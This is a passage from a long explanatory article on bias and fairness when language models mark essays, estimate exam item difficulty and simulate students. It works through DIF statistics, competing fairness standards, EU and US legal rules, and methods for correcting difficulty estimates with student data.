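Not all of these changes are harmful. An English learner who writes "he go" may not know the rule, while a native speaker may have made a slip, so a longer explanation could help the learner more. Simple sentences may help a student who has trouble reading. Tan and colleagues accept that feedback can reasonably depend on the student, as long as teachers know what the system is doing and why.

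Adapting feedback to the student becomes harder to defend when the feedback leaves out a problem that is still in the essay. Missing evidence weakens an argument whoever wrote it. An English learner who receives only grammar corrections can make them all and still hand in a weak argument. One check is to list an essay's main weaknesses in advance, then count how many the feedback mentions each time the student is described differently. Feedback that covers the same weaknesses in simpler words looks like adaptation, but replacing some of them with praise suggests lowered expectations.

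The type of description also matters. A learning disability may be relevant to how a teacher should explain something, although the label covers very different needs. Being Black is not a learning need and is no reason to comment less on evidence. A student's gender also doesn't mean that an essay about a landform on Mars needs more empathy.

Tan and colleagues did not measure which feedback helped students improve, so we can't tell from their word counts how much harm these changes do. They cite research that found some teachers give minority students more praise and less criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing.

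### Comparison with human markers

Teachers react to similar cues. In an experiment by Quinn (2022), teachers graded a second-grader's story in which the writer's brother was called either Dashawn or Connor. The two versions differed only in that name and the name of the brother's friend. According to The Hechinger Report, about 30 percent of teachers rated the Dashawn version at grade level or above, compared with 35 percent for the Connor version. Deleting the student's own name would not have helped there either. Quinn recommends standardized rubrics as a remedy for teachers.

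Human bias does not always disadvantage minorities. Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026), in *Discrimination in Grading?*, found that minority students in Germany trailed other students by less in their teachers' ratings than in anonymously graded tests. Teachers may have been more generous to them or considered things the tests did not measure.

Markers also disagree for reasons unrelated to the student's background. Under the TOEFL procedure Gayed describes, two raters score each essay on a five-point scale, and a third steps in only if their scores differ by more than one point. The gap between European and East Asian writers is 0.2 to 0.3 points, well below the difference allowed between raters, so nobody would notice it in a single essay.

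Over many essays, though, a small bias can matter more than a large random disagreement. Suppose a marker's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Averaged over 25 of a student's essays, that standard deviation falls to 0.1 points, but a bias of 0.3 points against the student's group stays at 0.3. If one model marks every essay, the student also has no chance of getting a later marker with a different bias.

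The fairest comparison would have teachers and models mark the same work under the same names. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a trial close to this in *Teacher Biases and AI*. Teachers grade identical work under randomly assigned names, some without AI and some with it, so the researchers can measure whether AI assistance widens or narrows the gap in grades between names.

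## When a judgement should depend on the group and when it should not

A finished essay should get the same mark whoever wrote it, but an estimate of the percentage of students who will answer a question correctly should depend on who the students are. Many uses of language models fall between these two cases, such as picking questions for a student or warning that a question looks unfair. For these uses, someone has to decide whether the student's group may influence the output.

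Brant and colleagues write that a model that ignores students' backgrounds may apply a "one-size-fits-all" idea of difficulty. They add that if a model is biased or reacts too strongly to backgrounds, using it to choose test questions may amplify existing inequalities.

### One standard for everyone

Suppose a teacher in the Philippines wants a short algebra quiz on which the class will average about 70 percent, and asks a model that gives the Hungarian results whatever country the prompt names. From the five TIMSS items tabulated earlier, the teacher would pick the three with estimates of 69, 70 and 79 percent. Philippine students scored 44, 22 and 25 percent on them, an average of 30. Most of the class would probably get at most one question right, and the teacher might conclude that the class had fallen behind when the quiz was too hard.

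The model's output would not reveal the problem, because the estimates are accurate for some students. The country-cue experiment on ENEM may show a mild form of this error, since the ratings barely changed, but only if the ratings were meant to reflect percent correct.

### Easier questions for one region

Suppose a school system uses a two-stage adaptive test. Everyone answers ten questions, and the result determines whether the second set is easy or hard. The first set normally has difficulty b = 0, but a model predicts that students from one region will have an average ability of −1, so their first set has b = −1.

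One student from that region has an ability of +1. Under the Rasch model, the information an item provides about a student is P(1 − P), where P is the student's chance of answering correctly. This student has an 88 percent chance on each easy question and a 73 percent chance on each ordinary one, so an easy question provides 0.105 units of information and an ordinary one provides 0.197. It would take 19 easy questions to provide as much information as ten ordinary ones. The student also has a 28 percent chance of a perfect score on the easy set, compared with 4 percent on the ordinary set, and a perfect score doesn't show whether the student could have answered harder questions, or how much harder.

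The region can also affect the score directly. Many scoring methods combine a student's answers with a starting assumption about ability, called a prior. Suppose two students give the same answers and get nine of the ten easy questions right. If the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −1 for one student's region and at 0 for the other's, their most likely abilities, and so their scores, are 0.24 and 0.63.

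The results may then seem to confirm the expectation. Few students from the region will have answered hard questions correctly, partly because few saw any. However, if the model invented the difference and the region's real average is 0, the first set of questions should reveal the error, because students will get about 70 percent right instead of the expected 50.

A test that chooses each question based on the student's answers so far would soon move an able student to harder ones, so a bad starting point would waste only a few questions. A bad starting point does more harm in short tests and in tests with only one or two decision points.

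### Impact and DIF

A gap in percent correct between two groups is called impact if it reflects a difference in the ability being tested, and differential item functioning (DIF) if it appears even between students of equal ability. To tell them apart, psychometricians compare students from the two groups who have about the same ability, usually judged by total score.

Here are invented results for two items that 200 students from group A and 200 from group B answered:

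| Total score | Students in A | Students in B | Item 1, A correct | Item 1, B correct | Item 2, A correct | Item 2, B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 100 | 12 (30%) | 30 (30%) | 12 (30%) | 20 (20%) |
| Middle | 60 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) | 21 (35%) |
| High | 100 | 40 | 80 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 26 (65%) |
| All | 200 | 200 | 122 (61%) | 92 (46%) | 122 (61%) | 67 (33.5%) |

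On item 1, group B is 15 points behind overall, but students with similar total scores do equally well whichever group they are in. The gap arises only because more of group B have low total scores. On item 2, group B is behind at every total score level.

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the score levels into one figure. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the formula, which in this notation is

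α = Σ(A₁B₀/n) / Σ(B₁A₀/n)

A₁ and A₀ are the numbers of group A students at one score level who answered correctly and incorrectly, B₁ and B₀ are the same counts for group B, and n is the total number of students at that level. The sums run over all score levels. If α is 1, the item shows no DIF. If α is 2, the odds of a correct answer are twice as high for group A as for equally able students in group B.

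For item 1, both sums are 6 + 7.5 + 4.57, so α = 1. For item 2, the upper sum is

(12 × 80)/140 + (30 × 39)/120 + (80 × 14)/140 = 6.86 + 9.75 + 8.00 = 24.61

and the lower sum is

(20 × 28)/140 + (21 × 30)/120 + (26 × 20)/140 = 4.00 + 5.25 + 3.71 = 12.96

so α = 1.90. Test makers usually convert α to another scale:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln α

A negative value means the item favors group A. By the convention Maeda and Lu use, DIF is negligible if the value is between −1 and 1 or is not significantly different from zero. It is large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. Otherwise, it is intermediate. Item 2 has a value of −1.5, but with only 400 students its standard error is about 0.55. The value is significantly different from zero but not from −1, so the item's DIF is intermediate.

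An item can also have DIF when both groups have equal overall results on it. If 45, 42 and 35 students in group B had answered item 2 correctly at the three levels, both groups would have scored 61 percent. The MH D-DIF would be +1.7, because group B would have done better than equally able students in group A.

### Forecast the impact, review the DIF

Any forecast of percent correct should account for impact. The estimate for group B on item 1 should be 46 percent, and raising it to 61 percent to avoid treating the groups differently would make it wrong.

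If group B's students had done as well on item 2 as group A's students with the same scores, 46 percent of them would have answered correctly, so 15 points of the 27.5-point gap are impact and 12.5 are DIF. The forecast for group B on the item as it stands should still be 33.5 percent, but the test maker should find out what causes the DIF before using the item. If the cause is an unfamiliar word and replacing it removes the DIF, the forecast for group B rises to 46 percent, still 15 points below group A.

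DIF does not always mean that an item is unfair. Maeda and Lu give the example of writing items in English tests, on which girls often do better than boys with the same total score. Writing is part of what these tests are supposed to measure, so removing the items would make the tests worse.

Matching students on total score can also miss bias that affects the whole test. If every item is harder for one group for the same irrelevant reason, such as the language of the test, the group's total scores fall as well. The comparison then matches that group's students with less able students from the other group, so no single item looks unusually hard for them.

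### AI-written questions for Polish fourth-graders

Items can be wrong for the whole target group without being unfair to one part of it. *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, an October 2025 report for the IEA, which runs TIMSS, gives an example. Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues mixed AI-written items with real TIMSS items in a test for 1,201 fourth-graders in southern Poland. They corrected minor errors and removed repeated items, but only one set was further selected for quality, by teachers. In their pilot, they had asked GPT-4o for items suited to Polish students in grade 4, so the prompt included a cue.

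The researchers counted an item as too easy if its b was below −2 and too hard if it was above 2:

| Items | Number | Too easy | Too hard | Gender DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMSS mathematics | 47 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI-written mathematics | 48 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| TIMSS science | 48 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-written science | 48 | 5 | 13 | 2 |

A third of the AI-written items were at the wrong level for the students, compared with about one in twenty of the real ones. Many multiple-choice mathematics items were too easy and many open science questions were too hard, so a single wrong reference group can't easily explain the errors. Asking for more challenging items did not reliably produce harder ones.

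The researchers think teachers judged difficulty well, because only 3 of the 16 science items the teachers selected were outside the range, compared with 7 or 8 in the other AI-written sets. But in mathematics the teachers' selection did worst, with 6 of 16 outside the range.

The AI-written items showed no more DIF than the real ones. Of the four items with DIF, the three about electrical conductivity favored boys, and the one about staying healthy favored girls. The topic therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the item.

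This is reassuring only about large DIF between boys and girls. About 300 students answered each item, roughly 150 of each gender. With the Mantel-Haenszel method, samples of that size would give a standard error slightly above 0.6. After correction for about 95 tests per subject, an item would have needed a DIF value of roughly 2.2 to be significant, well above the 1.5 threshold for large DIF. The study also did not test for DIF between countries or between richer and poorer students.

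### Predicting DIF from an item's text

A language model that could detect DIF from an item's text would be useful, because the standard analysis needs hundreds or thousands of students from each group. Maeda and Lu made the largest attempt to build one, using 42,180 English and mathematics items for grades 3 to 11 that students in 20 US states and territories had answered. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it, to predict each item's DIF, and tested it on items not used in training.

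R² is the share of the variation in DIF that the predictions explain. Chance error in measuring DIF limits how high it can go. Subtracting the squared standard error from the total variance gives a rough ceiling, shown in the last column:

| Comparison | Students per item in the group named first | R² | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 1,323 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Asian and White | 253 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
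| Hispanic and White | 1,014 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Poorer and other students | 1,404 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Black and White | 244 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Students with and without disabilities | 324 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| English learners and other students | 438 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Native American and White | 166 | 0.04 | about 0 |

We can learn almost nothing about the model from the result for Native American students, since chance error could account for all the variation in their data. The result for English learners is more worrying. They had the most DIF, and most of it was real, yet the model predicted very little of it. One reason may be that Maeda and Lu left out reading and listening passages, which were too long for the model. Difficult language in those passages is an obvious possible source of DIF for English learners.

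The researchers also looked for the words that influenced the predictions. Many were ordinary subject terms such as "summarize" and "equation", which fits the idea that much DIF comes from legitimate parts of a test. Names such as John and Karen tended to go with DIF in favor of White students. Some words, such as "a" and "for", looked like noise. These are correlations, so replacing a word may leave the DIF unchanged.

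DeBERTa learned from thousands of items with known DIF. A general chatbot that receives only a cue such as "English learners" has a harder task, and no one seems to have published a direct test of it on exam items. The closest evidence comes from *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a 2026 conference paper in which GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered a depression questionnaire as people from different demographic groups. Their answers showed DIF between simulated men and women, but the patterns differed from those in real people's answers.

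*Predicting Differential Item Functioning with Machine Learning*, also from 2026, applies other machine-learning methods to PISA data from about 12,000 students in the United States, Germany and Canada. Its preliminary results suggest that interactive items and items with complex language disadvantage students with little access to technology.

Software may therefore help reviewers decide which items to read first. It can't yet replace data from students, and an unusually large shift on one item after a cue is weak evidence that the item has DIF.

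### Three standards of fairness

People who call a model fair may mean different things:

- **Same output:** changing only the student's group in the prompt leaves the output unchanged.
- **Equal accuracy:** the model's errors are equally large for every group.
- **Correct within groups:** the estimates for each group match that group's real results.

On item 1, 61 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B answered correctly. The table shows how four pairs of estimates do on each standard:

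| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Same output | Equal accuracy | Correct within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| 53.5 | 53.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 61 | 46 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 71 | 36 | No | Yes | No |

No pair of estimates can satisfy both "same output", which requires one number for both groups, and "correct within groups", which requires 61 for one group and 46 for the other. If the model gives both groups the same number, its errors for the two groups add up to at least 15 points.

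Equal accuracy does not settle the conflict, because a model can meet this standard by being equally wrong about every group. A model that gives both groups 53.5 is off by 7.5 points for each, and one that gives them 71 and 36 is off by 10 points for each, although it more than doubles the real gap. The standard is still useful for detecting a model that works well only for some students.

The conflict often disappears when the model has more information about the student. In the example, a student with a middling total score has a 50 percent chance of answering item 1 correctly in either group. Given the score, knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction, so the same output can be correct for both groups. On item 2, students with the same score have a 50 percent chance in one group and a 35 percent chance in the other, and fixing the item may be better than choosing between the standards.

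There is also no conflict in marking, as long as each piece of work has one correct mark. Estimates of item difficulty (b) on a common scale are similar across groups, except for items with differential item functioning (DIF).

The decision is hardest for a short test, because results on a few questions depend partly on luck. If one group really is weaker on average, a student from that group who does very well is somewhat more likely to have been lucky than a student from the stronger group who does equally well. Using a separate prior for each group therefore makes scores more accurate on average, but it also gives different scores for the same answers, as it did for the two students with 0.24 and 0.63. Most people would rightly find this unacceptable in an exam, which should reward what students show they can do. A longer test reduces the problem without requiring a group label. If both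 students had answered 36 of 40 such questions correctly, their scores would differ by about 0.2 instead of 0.4.

### The case for difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that producing the same output for every group is often the wrong goal, although many efforts to make language models fair aim for it. For example, the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that treats them alike gets the law wrong. They built a set of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios and tested whether ten models recognize differences that matter. This ability was separate from other kinds of fairness, and existing methods for reducing bias could make it worse.

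They also distinguish questions about facts, values and associations. What percentage of Philippine students can solve 4(x + 5) = 80 is a question of fact, and a model that gives the same answer for every country will get it wrong. Whether those students should take an easier exam is a question of values, which the percentage alone can't settle, since a country might keep the exam and improve the teaching.

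Knowing that a difference exists is much easier than knowing its size. The draft law is a rule that a model can look up or learn in training. But the gap between Hungary and the Philippines ranged from 6 to 54 points across the five TIMSS items, so knowing which country does better is not enough to estimate the gap on a given item.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a different explanation for models' failures. It proposes that models may recognize differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because deciding what the differences imply is harder. Its remedy is to have the model identify the relevant differences first and then make the decision, which improved results on four sets of questions with ten models. A similar method for exam items would have the model estimate each group's percent correct before choosing items, but the improvement on fairness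 questions doesn't mean that the percentages would be right.

### The case against group labels

Labelling a student's group can lead a model to use a stereotype instead of knowledge about that group. Researchers can detect this by comparing the gaps the model predicts between groups with the real ones. But this check requires student results, and people most want a model's estimate when they have none. The best substitute is to test the model on older items from the same exam and the same groups.

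Using a group label also means treating each student as average for the group. In the Mantel-Haenszel example, group B is clearly weaker overall, yet 40 of its 200 students have high total scores, and 40 of the 200 students in group A have low ones. If everyone in B got the easy questions and everyone in A got the hard ones, these 80 students would get questions at the wrong level. But many decisions, such as choosing items for a national exam, are about whole groups. For individuals, the group average is at best a starting guess, and a few well-chosen questions can replace it.

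Finally, the information behind a label may be out of date. Finland's average PISA reading score was 180 points above the Philippines' in 2018 but only 107 points above it in 2025. A model that had learned the 2018 gap would overstate the current one by about two-thirds. Leaving out the label does not fix this, because an estimate for unspecified students also depends on old text. With a label, the user at least knows which figures to check.

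### What testing standards require

The main professional rules in the United States are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish together. They treat fairness as part of whether a test measures what it should, which in practice means removing barriers unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, the item writers in Maeda and Lu's study had to avoid irrelevant content that gives some groups an advantage, as well as material likely to upset or distract test-takers.

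A difference in average scores between groups, known as impact, doesn't by itself make a test unfair. Maeda and Lu describe DIF analysis as a standard procedure and cite the *Standards* on the need for people to review the items it identifies. A language model's prediction could be a reason to add an item to that review, but not to drop the item automatically.

### What the law says

The European Union's AI Act classes several educational uses of AI as "high-risk", which means they are allowed under strict requirements. The list, reproduced in Media & Learning (2026), covers systems for deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes (including when the results steer a student's learning), assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Automated marking and the two-stage test described above would normally be covered. A tool that only helps a test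 writer estimate an item's difficulty is less clearly covered, because it doesn't evaluate any student.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment, notes that not every AI system in education is high-risk. Even a system for one of the listed uses can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. But systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, and a test that predicts a student's ability from personal details would probably count as profiling.

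Nobody can check for bias between groups without knowing who belongs to them, so under the same amendment the European Union now lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A developer could therefore use ethnic origin to test a marking system without giving that information to the system when it marks students' work.

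The United States has a much narrower rule that comes close to requiring the same output for the same answers. In the 1980s, the federal employment service converted job applicants' aptitude scores to percentiles within their own racial group, so applicants with the same answers could get different results. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring test that used a separate prior for each racial group would presumably break this rule. The ban covers tests for hiring and promotion. It doesn't apply to school exams, which are subject to other discrimination laws, or to forecasts of how many students in a group will answer an item correctly.

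## Adapting difficulty estimates with student data instead of labels

If students in the Philippines have already answered some items, a test maker can estimate how difficult new items will be for them without putting "the Philippines" in the prompt. The test maker can compare a model's estimates for the answered items with the real results and use the differences to correct its estimates for the new ones. The correction can be a single added number, or it can involve training a model on millions of answers.

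### Adding a constant

All ten models in the ENEM study rated the items too easy on average, so Brant and colleagues tried the simplest correction:

y* = ŷ + c

The corrected rating y* is the model's rating ŷ plus a constant c, which is learned from items with known difficulty. The value of c that minimizes the squared error is the average of y − ŷ over those items, where y is the true difficulty. The researchers tested each constant on items they had not used to calculate it.

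The correction cut o3's RMSE by 1.73 points, from 3.53 to 1.80. RMSE has two parts:

RMSE² = (average error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

Adding the same constant to every estimate removes only the average error, which for o3 was about 3 points (√(3.53² − 1.80²)). It doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the rank correlation stayed at 0.21.

Even after the correction, no model matched the RMSE of 1.19 that comes from giving every item the average difficulty. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with 1.57. Multiplying the ratings by a slope as well (y* = aŷ + c) reduced the RMSE of most models by another 0.3 to 0.9 points, but mostly by pulling all the ratings towards the average. For example, o3's ratings are so weakly related to real difficulty that the best slope is small. The published figures suggest about 0.15, so two items that o3 rated 4 points apart would end up only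 0.6 points apart.

Adding the constant also made many individual ratings worse. The share of ratings within one point of the true value rose for o3 but fell for the other nine models, with Phi-4's dropping from 57.5 to 36.1 percent. A minority of very large underestimates probably raised the constant, so adding it pushed nearly correct ratings too high. Using the median error instead of the average would reduce this problem.

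A correction constant is valid only for the model and prompt that produced the ratings. o3's RMSE with its best prompt was only 2.25 before correction, so adding 3 points to those ratings would overcorrect them. Brant and colleagues also advise rechecking the constant whenever the students or the scale change.

### A separate constant for each population

To adapt estimates of percent correct, a test maker can calculate one constant from Hungarian results and another from Philippine results. Suppose a model's estimates match the Hungarian results for the five TIMSS items tabulated earlier. Philippine students scored 29 points lower on average, so their constant is −29:

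| Item | Model's estimate | Corrected for the Philippines | Real Philippine result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of −3x | 69 | 40 | 44 |
| What k stands for | 31 | 2 | 25 |
| Find y from two equations | 47 | 18 | 35 |
| Solve 4(x + 5) = 80 | 70 | 41 | 22 |
| Which statement is true | 79 | 50 | 25 |

The corrected estimates have exactly the right average, but the two items with the lowest estimated difficulty are among the hardest for Philippine students. Adding the same constant to every estimate can't fix this because it doesn't change their order.

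The estimate of 2 percent is also implausible for a four-option item, which students would get right 25 percent of the time by guessing. Adding the constant to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), would keep every estimate between 0 and 100 percent. This would also fit the Rasch model better, because in that model a difference in ability shifts a student's log-odds by the same amount on every item. However, the items would still be in the wrong order.

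### What a small pilot adds

A pilot can correct the order because it provides separate evidence about each item. If a share p of n students answer an item correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 students and half answering correctly, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The true figure for the population could easily be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many students.

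This calculation assumes that the test maker picks students at random. Four classes of 25 provide less information, because classmates share a teacher and often resemble each other in other ways. If differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in answers, the standard error rises from 5 points to about 9.

A test maker can also combine the pilot with the model's estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate:

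combined estimate = w × pilot result + (1 − w) × model's estimate

w = E² / (E² + S²)

E is the model's typical error after correction and S is the pilot's standard error. In the earlier comparison using twelve TIMSS items, Hungarian figures corrected by a constant were still off by about 14 points for the Philippines. With E = 14 and about half of the students answering correctly, the results are:

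| Pilot students | Pilot's standard error | Weight on the pilot | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.44 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 0.70 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.89 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 2.5 |

The model's estimate helps a lot when only ten students have answered and hardly at all when 100 have. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* suggests using such estimates before the pilot to pick out items that look unusually easy or hard, so that someone can review them.

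Models can also help correct for an unrepresentative pilot. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, used a pilot of 74 people and had models predict the answers of both those people and the other 1,392. Its estimate for the population is

pilot average + λ × (average prediction for the others − average prediction for the pilot group)

where λ depends on how well the predictions matched the real answers in the pilot. Suppose 50 percent of pilot students answer an exam item correctly, and a model predicts 70 percent for them and 64 percent for everyone else. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 50 + 0.5 × (64 − 70) = 47 percent. The model's predictions are 20 points too high for the pilot group, but an error that is the same for both groups cancels out.

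### Learning which features make items hard

A system can learn more than a constant from items with known difficulty. *Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (Razavi and Powers, 2025) used 5,170 mathematics and reading items for American children from kindergarten to grade 5. A language model described each item's features, such as the kind of thinking it required, and a separate statistical model learned to predict difficulty from these features. The correlation between predicted and real difficulty reached 0.87, higher than for the language model's direct ratings.

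A less demanding method is to put a few items and their real difficulties in the prompt. *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six areas of primary-school mathematics, with real difficulties from an online learning system. The model's ratings of single items agreed moderately to strongly with those difficulties when the prompt included examples and the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to each possible rating.

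A test maker could adapt either method to a population by supplying difficulties from its students, such as Philippine students instead of Hungarian ones. Neither study tested whether this produces the right differences between populations.

### Profiles of what students get wrong

Krishnan and Savelka (2026), in *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, started from the mistakes of real students. Their data came from Eedi, the British learning platform, where 4,918 students had given about 1.4 million answers to 948 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Their method has four steps:

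1. **Find the groups.** Latent class analysis sorts students into groups with similar patterns of right and wrong answers. A standard criterion that balances fit against complexity favored five groups.
2. **Describe them.** For each group, the researchers picked the five questions on which it did best relative to the other groups and the five on which it did worst. Claude Opus 4.5 turned these into a name and a description.
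3. **Simulate their choices.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a picture of each question and one description at a time. It estimated the probability that such a student would choose each option.
4. **Predict difficulty.** A ridge regression, which is a linear regression that discourages large coefficients, learned to predict IRT difficulty from these estimates and the question's topic. The inputs included each profile's chance of a correct answer and how much the five chances varied.

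One profile, "The Conceptual Reasoner", describes a student who can explain why dividing by a fraction can make a number bigger but cannot work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4. Another, "The Rule Memorizer", describes a student who applies formulas accurately but has little sense of how large a number is.

The predictions explained 68.6 percent of the variance in difficulty (R² = 0.686) on questions held out from the regression. An earlier method, from *Reasoning and Sampling-Augmented MCQ Difficulty Prediction via LLMs* (Feng, Sireci and colleagues, 2025), explained 52.5 percent on Eedi questions. It also learned from real students' choices, but represented students as random points on two ability scales instead of as profiles.

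Krishnan and Savelka caution that the two results are not directly comparable. They used 900 questions, including some with diagrams, while Feng and colleagues used 327 without diagrams. The two studies also split their data differently and estimated the true difficulties separately. R² depends on how much difficulty varies among the questions, and the published errors imply that it varied more in the newer study. With the earlier study's variance, the newer method's average squared error would give an R² of about 0.65, so the difference in variance explains only a small part of the improvement.

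The study does not show how much the profiles contributed. Krishnan and Savelka did not test the same method without them, and the regression alone could correct estimates that are too high or too low overall and adjust for harder topics. One useful control would be to ask Claude for the choices of an unspecified student and fit the same regression. Another would be to use five invented profiles. If the invented profiles worked as well as the real ones, the students' patterns of errors would not be the reason for the improvement.

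### Why a profile differs from a label

A profile such as "cannot subtract fractions with different denominators" specifies which items a student should get wrong, whereas "a student in the Philippines" leaves the model to infer the errors from its associations with the country. A teacher can also check the skill profile by giving the student a few questions, and can update it once the student has learned the skill.

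Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, included a comparison without profiles. They used the answers of 536 middle-school students to 15 fraction-subtraction items. Each simulated student had mastered some of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, which gives 32 possible profiles. In one condition, all profiles were equally likely. In another, they were as common as in the real group. The baseline prompt had no profile and asked for the answers of "a typical student". The table shows results for three of the eight model configurations:

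| Model | Measure | No profile | Equal mix | Real mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | Rank correlation | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | RMSE | 6.31 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| | RMSE | 5.95 | 1.07 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| | RMSE | 4.50 | 4.56 | 3.78 |

Part of the improvement over the baseline comes from the baseline's poor prompt. Asking the model for a typical student's answers 536 times produces nearly the same answers every time, however well the model can estimate difficulty.

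Comparing the two mixes is more informative, because the prompts differ only in how common each profile is. The real mix mostly improved the level of the estimates for Gemini but made it worse for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's simulated students already scored 2.8 points out of 15 too high for their profiles, and the real mix had more students who had mastered everything. Knowing the population's skills therefore helps only if the model simulates each profile well.

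Zhou and colleagues took the real skill mix from the same students whose results they were trying to predict, so they treat its benefit as an upper limit. The items have also been public for decades. A stronger test would take the skill mixes of two populations and check whether the method predicts the gap between their results on each item.

### Training on students' answers

Researchers can also train a model to answer as students of a given ability do. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) did this with small Llama models. Their data consisted of about 85,000 scored answers by 63,000 American students to 49 reading questions, and 10,834 answers by 246 college students to 50 programming problems.

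They first fitted an IRT model to estimate each student's ability, then trained a language model to write each student's answer given the question and that ability. In a second round, they trained the model on pairs of real answers to prefer the one whose score was more likely for a student of the stated ability. Finally, the model wrote thousands of answers to new questions. Another trained model scored these answers, and an IRT model turned the scores into difficulty estimates.

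The table shows rank correlations for the larger of the two model sizes. "Ability" is the correlation between the requested ability and the simulated answer's score, and "difficulty" is the correlation between estimated and real difficulty.

| Method | Reading: ability | Reading: difficulty | Programming: ability | Programming: difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
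| Trained on answers | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Both rounds of training | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Training made the model respond to ability, which prompting had failed to do. The second round of training greatly improved the match with ability but did not improve the order of the reading questions. Copying the difficulty of the most similar training question already gave a correlation of 0.52. Each round of cross-validation had about ten test questions, so small differences mean little.

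Ormerod and Kim (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, used far more data, with 13.88 million answers to 4,848 mathematics items. They trained a model on 20 ability labels, from "Foundational" to "Elite mastery", and its difficulty estimates correlated with the real values at 0.85. The best text-only comparison model reached 0.75, though their model's access to the pictures in the items may explain part of the difference. In this study, "Basic" means an ability from −0.9 to −0.6, and the model learned from real answers how students in that range respond.

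Such a model can adapt to a population without a group name. The test maker multiplies the chance of a correct answer at each ability level by the share of the population at that level and adds up the results. In the earlier DIF example, this gives the right percentages for both groups on item 1 but overestimates group B's percentage on item 2. A test maker therefore still needs separate data from group B to find items with DIF.

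### A trained model against a prompted one

Quesen (2026), in *If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student*, compared training with prompting for simulating students at six set ability levels. The study used five grade 8 reading questions from NAEP, the US national assessment. Quesen trained a small version of Qwen on more than 30 student answers, each with an ability estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash received no training, but its prompt contained the scoring rubric, scored examples with ability estimates, and the scores to expect at the requested level.

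Neither model wrote convincing answers for weak students. The trained model cited evidence from the text in 70 to 100 percent of its answers at levels where students should show limited ability. On the hardest question, the length of Gemini's answers hardly changed with the ability level requested. Quesen concludes that neither method is ready for operational use. If simulated weak students do too well, a difficult question will look easier than it is.

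The trained model had very little training data compared with the tens of thousands of answers in the *SMART* study, so its failure is weak evidence about whether training works in general. The prompted model is easier to set up, but it also depends on earlier student data, since someone must first score the examples and estimate the students' abilities.

### How past bias can carry forward

Student answers reflect the particular students who gave them and the teaching they had at the time. If schools in one region used to skip fractions, a model trained on data from those years will keep predicting low scores on fractions after the curriculum changes. Human scores can also be biased. If graders marked non-native writers too harshly, a scoring model trained on those marks may also mark simulated answers from non-native writers too harshly, making the questions look harder for them than they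 are.

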